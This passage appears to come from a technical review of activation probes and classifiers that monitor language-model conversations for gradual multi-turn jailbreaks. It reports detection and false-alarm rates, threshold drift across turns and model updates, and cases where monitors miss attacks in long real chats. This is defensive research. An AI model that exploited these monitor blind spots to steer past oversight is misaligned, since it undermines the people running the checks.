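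### Measuring the path

*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026), released in April, describes a detector of this kind. At each user turn, the detector records one activation vₜ at the last token of the conversation so far and calculates five numbers. The last column gives their values at the third turn of a conversation with activations (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 5).

| Feature | Calculation | Example |
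|---|---|---|
| Size of the latest change, dₜ | Length of vₜ − vₜ₋₁ | 3.16 |
| Similarity to the previous turn | Cosine of vₜ and vₜ₋₁ | 0.80 |
| Path length | d₂ + … + dₜ | 4.58 |
| Acceleration | dₜ − dₜ₋₁ | 1.75 |
| Mean change | Path length / (t − 1) | 2.29 |

None of these five numbers depends on where the path leads. If the first coordinate is the refusal projection, it falls from 4 to 0 in the example but rises from 3 to 5 on the mirror-image path (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 0), and the five numbers are the same for both paths. The detector therefore also gets the full activation at the current turn. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, turns these inputs into a score from 0 to 1, and the monitor flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

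Kulkarni left out the turn number so that the classifier couldn't use conversation length as a shortcut, and detection improved by 1.2 percentage points. But dividing the path length by the mean change always gives one less than the turn number, so the classifier can in principle still recover it.

### Synthetic attacks and real chats

The first tests used conversations written by a language model, 1,125 for training and 797 for testing. The attacks begin with harmless questions, then enter a "pivoting" phase in which the user steers towards the goal, and end with openly harmful requests. In Gemma 3 27B, a classifier given only the current activation caught 76.2% of the attacks. With the five numbers added, the classifier caught 93.8% and flagged 3.5% of harmless conversations.

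It failed on real chats. Classifiers trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of the harmless chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between users and older models. Kulkarni then added 1,200 of these chats to the training data, along with 300 conversations from SafeDialBench, a benchmark that contains only attacks. These are the results for the four models tested, which have 24 to 70 billion parameters:

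| Test conversations | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 89–96% | 0.5–2.0% |
| SafeDialBench | 99.5–100% | None in the test |
| Real chats | 52–58% | 4.9–6.9% |

The best overall result was in Qwen2.5 32B, where the monitor caught 89.4% of attacks with a 2.4% false alarm rate. Only 166 of the 963 attacks in that test came from real chats, so the detection rate mostly reflects the other two sources. The false alarm rate doesn't match the separate results for Qwen, which were 2.0% on 200 synthetic harmless conversations and 5.4% on 634 real ones, or 4.6% combined.

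"Attack" also means something different in the real chats, where a turn counts as one if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the message, so an abusive user counts as an attacker even without steering the conversation. The first flagged message comes about a quarter of the way through a real chat, compared with four fifths of the way through a synthetic attack. A detector of gradual steering may therefore find little in the real chats.

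The detector caught the smallest share of attacks in real chats with more than 20 turns, 31% to 42%, compared with 53% to 58% in chats of up to ten turns. Kulkarni suggests that attacks stand out less in long chats because harmless ones also accumulate drift. That drift should also cause more false alarms, but the false positive rate in these chats was 0% to 2.9%, lower than in the short ones. If all scores were lower late in a conversation while the threshold stayed at 0.5, both detections and false alarms would fall. The study also cut inputs off at 4,096 tokens, which a chat of more than 20 turns can exceed, so the detector may not have received some of the later turns.

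### A threshold that fails while the ranking survives

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones. The threshold is 2. Late in a conversation, all scores fall by 1.5.

| Stage | Mean scores | Threshold | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 and 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
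| Late | −1.5 and 2.5 | 2 | 31% | 0.02% |
| Late | −1.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

No single threshold suits both stages. The midpoint, 1.25, misses 11% of the late harmful requests and flags 11% of the early harmless ones. The AUROC hardly shows this problem. It stays at 0.998 within each stage, and pooling equal numbers of early and late requests lowers it only to 0.989.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate by turn. A developer can collect harmless conversations, record the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of the scores at each turn, and replace each score sₜ with

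zₜ = (sₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

In the example, a typical harmful request then scores 4 at either stage. Token count may be a better basis than turn number, since a turn can be one line or a whole document.

This calibration needs only harmless conversations, but it assumes that scores for harmful requests shift by the same amount as scores for harmless ones. In one test described earlier, the refusal projection fell in longer inputs for harmful requests and barely moved for harmless ones. Calibrating on harmless conversations would then change almost nothing, and the monitor would still miss attacks. Measuring the miss rate late in a conversation requires test conversations with harmful requests at that point.

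### A new chance of a false alarm at every turn

A monitor that flags a whole conversation after one high score at any turn has the same problem as a maximum over tokens, because the chance of a false alarm grows with length. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per turn, it would wrongly flag 9.5% of harmless conversations with 100 independent turns.

False alarms on different turns of a real conversation are probably not independent. In Kulkarni's combined test, the detector for Qwen flagged about 2% of harmless turns, and conversations averaged about eight user turns. If false alarms were independent, about 15% of harmless conversations would contain at least one, which is several times the reported rate. Either the false alarms cluster in a few conversations, or many of them occur on the harmless opening turns of attacks, which the 2% figure may include.

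The chance of any false alarm in a conversation can't exceed the sum of the rates at each turn, however the turns depend on each other. A rate of 0.01% per turn therefore guarantees at most 1% over 100 turns, but setting a threshold that precisely takes a very large sample. With 1,000 harmless examples, even a 1% threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. A more practical method is to take the highest zₜ in each of many harmless 100-turn conversations and choose the threshold that 1% of them exceed. This accounts for the clustering automatically.

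Repeated checks also make early-warning results harder to interpret. Kulkarni's detectors flagged 22% to 26% of the original synthetic attacks before the first openly harmful turn, and 66% to 83% of attacks with a longer pivoting phase. A longer phase gives the detector more evidence but also more chances to fire, so the comparison needs harmless conversations of the same length as a control.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, show that a threshold can transfer very badly. They adapted GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, to conversations by scoring every run of three consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score. GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" to a prompt, calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely, and compares this gradient with the one that known harmful prompts produce.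 They tested the adapted detector on 537 attack conversations written by people.

| Harmless conversations | AUROC | Flagged at the threshold chosen on synthetic chats |
|---|---|---|
| 183 synthetic chats | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| 2,000 real chats from WildChat | 0.76 | 90.9% |

Length can't be the main cause of the failure, although longer real chats gave the detector more chances to fire than the synthetic chats, which mostly had two turns. Of the real chats, 740 had only two or three user turns. The detector left only 183 real chats of any length unflagged, so it must have flagged at least 75% of these short ones. The content of real chats must therefore explain most of the failure. Some contained jailbreak templates or other hostile text, but Sheta and colleagues kept them because a deployed monitor would receive such chats too.

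They recommend length-dependent thresholds but didn't test any. Their detector uses gradients instead of activations, so its error rates don't apply to a refusal probe.

More context doesn't always help such a detector. In conversations with seven or more user turns, scoring each message separately gave an AUROC of 0.86, while scoring all the user's messages as one text gave 0.74. More context did help in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026), which compares the text with typical harmful and harmless examples. Reading the user's accumulated messages instead of only the latest one cut false alarms from 51% to 22% and misses from 6.3% to 4.2%. The attacks split their instructions across turns, so a single message contained little evidence. The threshold was also set using complete prompts, which are more like an accumulated history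 than a single message. A second classifier with a threshold set using complete prompts flagged every harmless conversation, with or without the history.

### From single messages to conversations

Probes for missing information are the clearest case of failure to transfer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single questions to detect whether the model had enough information to answer. They then applied them to 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per turn, so the task becomes answerable partway through.

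In three of four models, the unchanged probes had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and later layers. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe mostly ranks cases in the wrong order. Probes refitted on the conversations reached about 0.93. The refitted direction was 57 to 81 degrees away from every direction in the subspace that the single-question directions span. By comparison, directions from two halves of the same single-question dataset differed by only 14 to 29 degrees.

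The refitted probes' success is less impressive because the task is more likely to be complete in later turns, and a turn's relative position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.934. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns with the same number, the refitted probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, about as well as a classifier that only counts the user's words. A model may also represent an incomplete opening message in a chat differently from a question with a missing fact. The result therefore shows that a probe can fail badly when it moves from single messages to conversations, but it doesn't establish that a refusal probe would.

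A test on harmful content was more encouraging. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), two OpenAI researchers trained probes for harassment and violence on a ChatGPT model and tested how well they transferred between single messages and multi-turn chats. The probe designs transferred about equally well between the two formats, but some did much worse than others when the language changed. The study leaves out most of what a monitor's developer would need to know. It plots AUROC without separating early turns from late ones, doesn't test a fixed threshold, and uses passages that are typically hundreds of tokens long, far shorter than a 50-turn conversation.

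Long replies are a further difficulty. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. They scored each probe from 0, no better than chance, to 1, a perfect ranking of the answers by quality. For Llama-3.1 8B, a probe on the middle layer gave these results:

| Answers | Test data like the training data | Other datasets or tasks |
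|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.63 | 0.26–0.46 |
| Long | 0.32 | 0.03–0.12 |

New probes trained on each dataset still worked, so the activations contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed. Part of the drop for long answers depends on the measure of correctness. With a language model as the judge, the scores on other data were 0.08 to 0.14. The study varied the dataset and used only answers from single exchanges, so it can't show whether probes get worse as a conversation grows.

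### Frozen thresholds after a model update

Nobody seems to have measured how a safety probe's false positive rate changes with depth in otherwise identical conversations. The closest parallel is a change of model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a newer version without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 tests on 16 updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

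| Update of Mistral 7B | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% |
| Chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | About a twentieth of the earlier rate | 74% → 37% |

AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in the 18 tests. A developer who checked only the ranking would have approved every update.

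The changes were mostly simple shifts and rescalings of the scores. Adjusting the old harmless scores to the new mean and standard deviation predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 cases for which the researchers had registered predictions. Adjusting only the mean did so in 73%. If conversation depth has a similar effect, calibration by turn has to correct both the mean and the standard deviation, as the formula for zₜ does.

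In nine tests, Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target each time. The reset doesn't always restore the detection rate. After the first update in the table, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update.

A developer could do the same for conversations by placing stored harmless requests after 1, 10 and 50 turns of harmless chat. The update study used only single-message prompts, so it provides no evidence that the scores would shift over a conversation.

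One can also change the probe's input instead of resetting the threshold. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples. Probes that use these angles kept their performance better than ordinary probes after model updates, though the main results are again AUROC. If the reference examples were run after the monitored conversation, a shift common to all activations would partly cancel, but this is untested.

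### When harmless conversations look suspicious

A sceptic could argue that drift and a low refusal reading are both weak evidence of an attack. Harmless conversations drift whenever the user changes the subject. Refusal readings are normally low for any request the model should answer, so a drop may only mean that the user has moved from a delicate question to an ordinary one. The few studies that have tracked refusal readings turn by turn mostly used attacks, so they can't show how often the same pattern appears in harmless conversations.

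Kulkarni's results bear out the objection as far as drift is concerned:

| Information used | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Path length alone | 99–100% | 29–62% |
| The five path features | 87–93% | 57–74% |
| Path features and current activation | 85–89% | 2–4% |

The usual reply is that combining signals works where single signals fail, and the last row supports this. Drift shows that the conversation has changed, and the current activation helps identify what it has changed to.

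However, part of the gain may come from the detector recognising which dataset a conversation came from. All the SafeDialBench conversations are attacks, as are three quarters of the synthetic ones, while about four fifths of the real chats are harmless. A classifier that flagged everything except the real chats would catch 83% of the attacks with 24% false alarms. The detector must have learned more than this, since it also separates attacks from harmless conversations within the synthetic set. But its near-perfect score on SafeDialBench is weak evidence that it can detect attacks, because the dataset has no harmless conversations in the same style. Detectors trained without SafeDialBench caught none of its attacks.

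Combining signals doesn't always help. When Tillman and Mossing combined a probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer about whether a text was harmful, the combination performed hardly better than the stronger of the two alone.

The signals can also come from the text instead of activations. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built a detector that encodes the text of each turn separately and then relates the turns to one another. On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94. It scored 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and raised half as many false alarms. Testing text-based and activation-based detectors on the same conversations would show whether activations add anything to what a good text-based detector finds.

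Kulkarni proposes a more direct way to handle harmless drift but leaves it to future work. Each attack would have a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and the detector would subtract the counterpart's change in activation from the attack's at every turn. The difference should reflect the user's intent more than the topic. A live conversation has no such counterpart, so the method couldn't run in this form on real traffic, but it could help researchers find a better signal in the laboratory.
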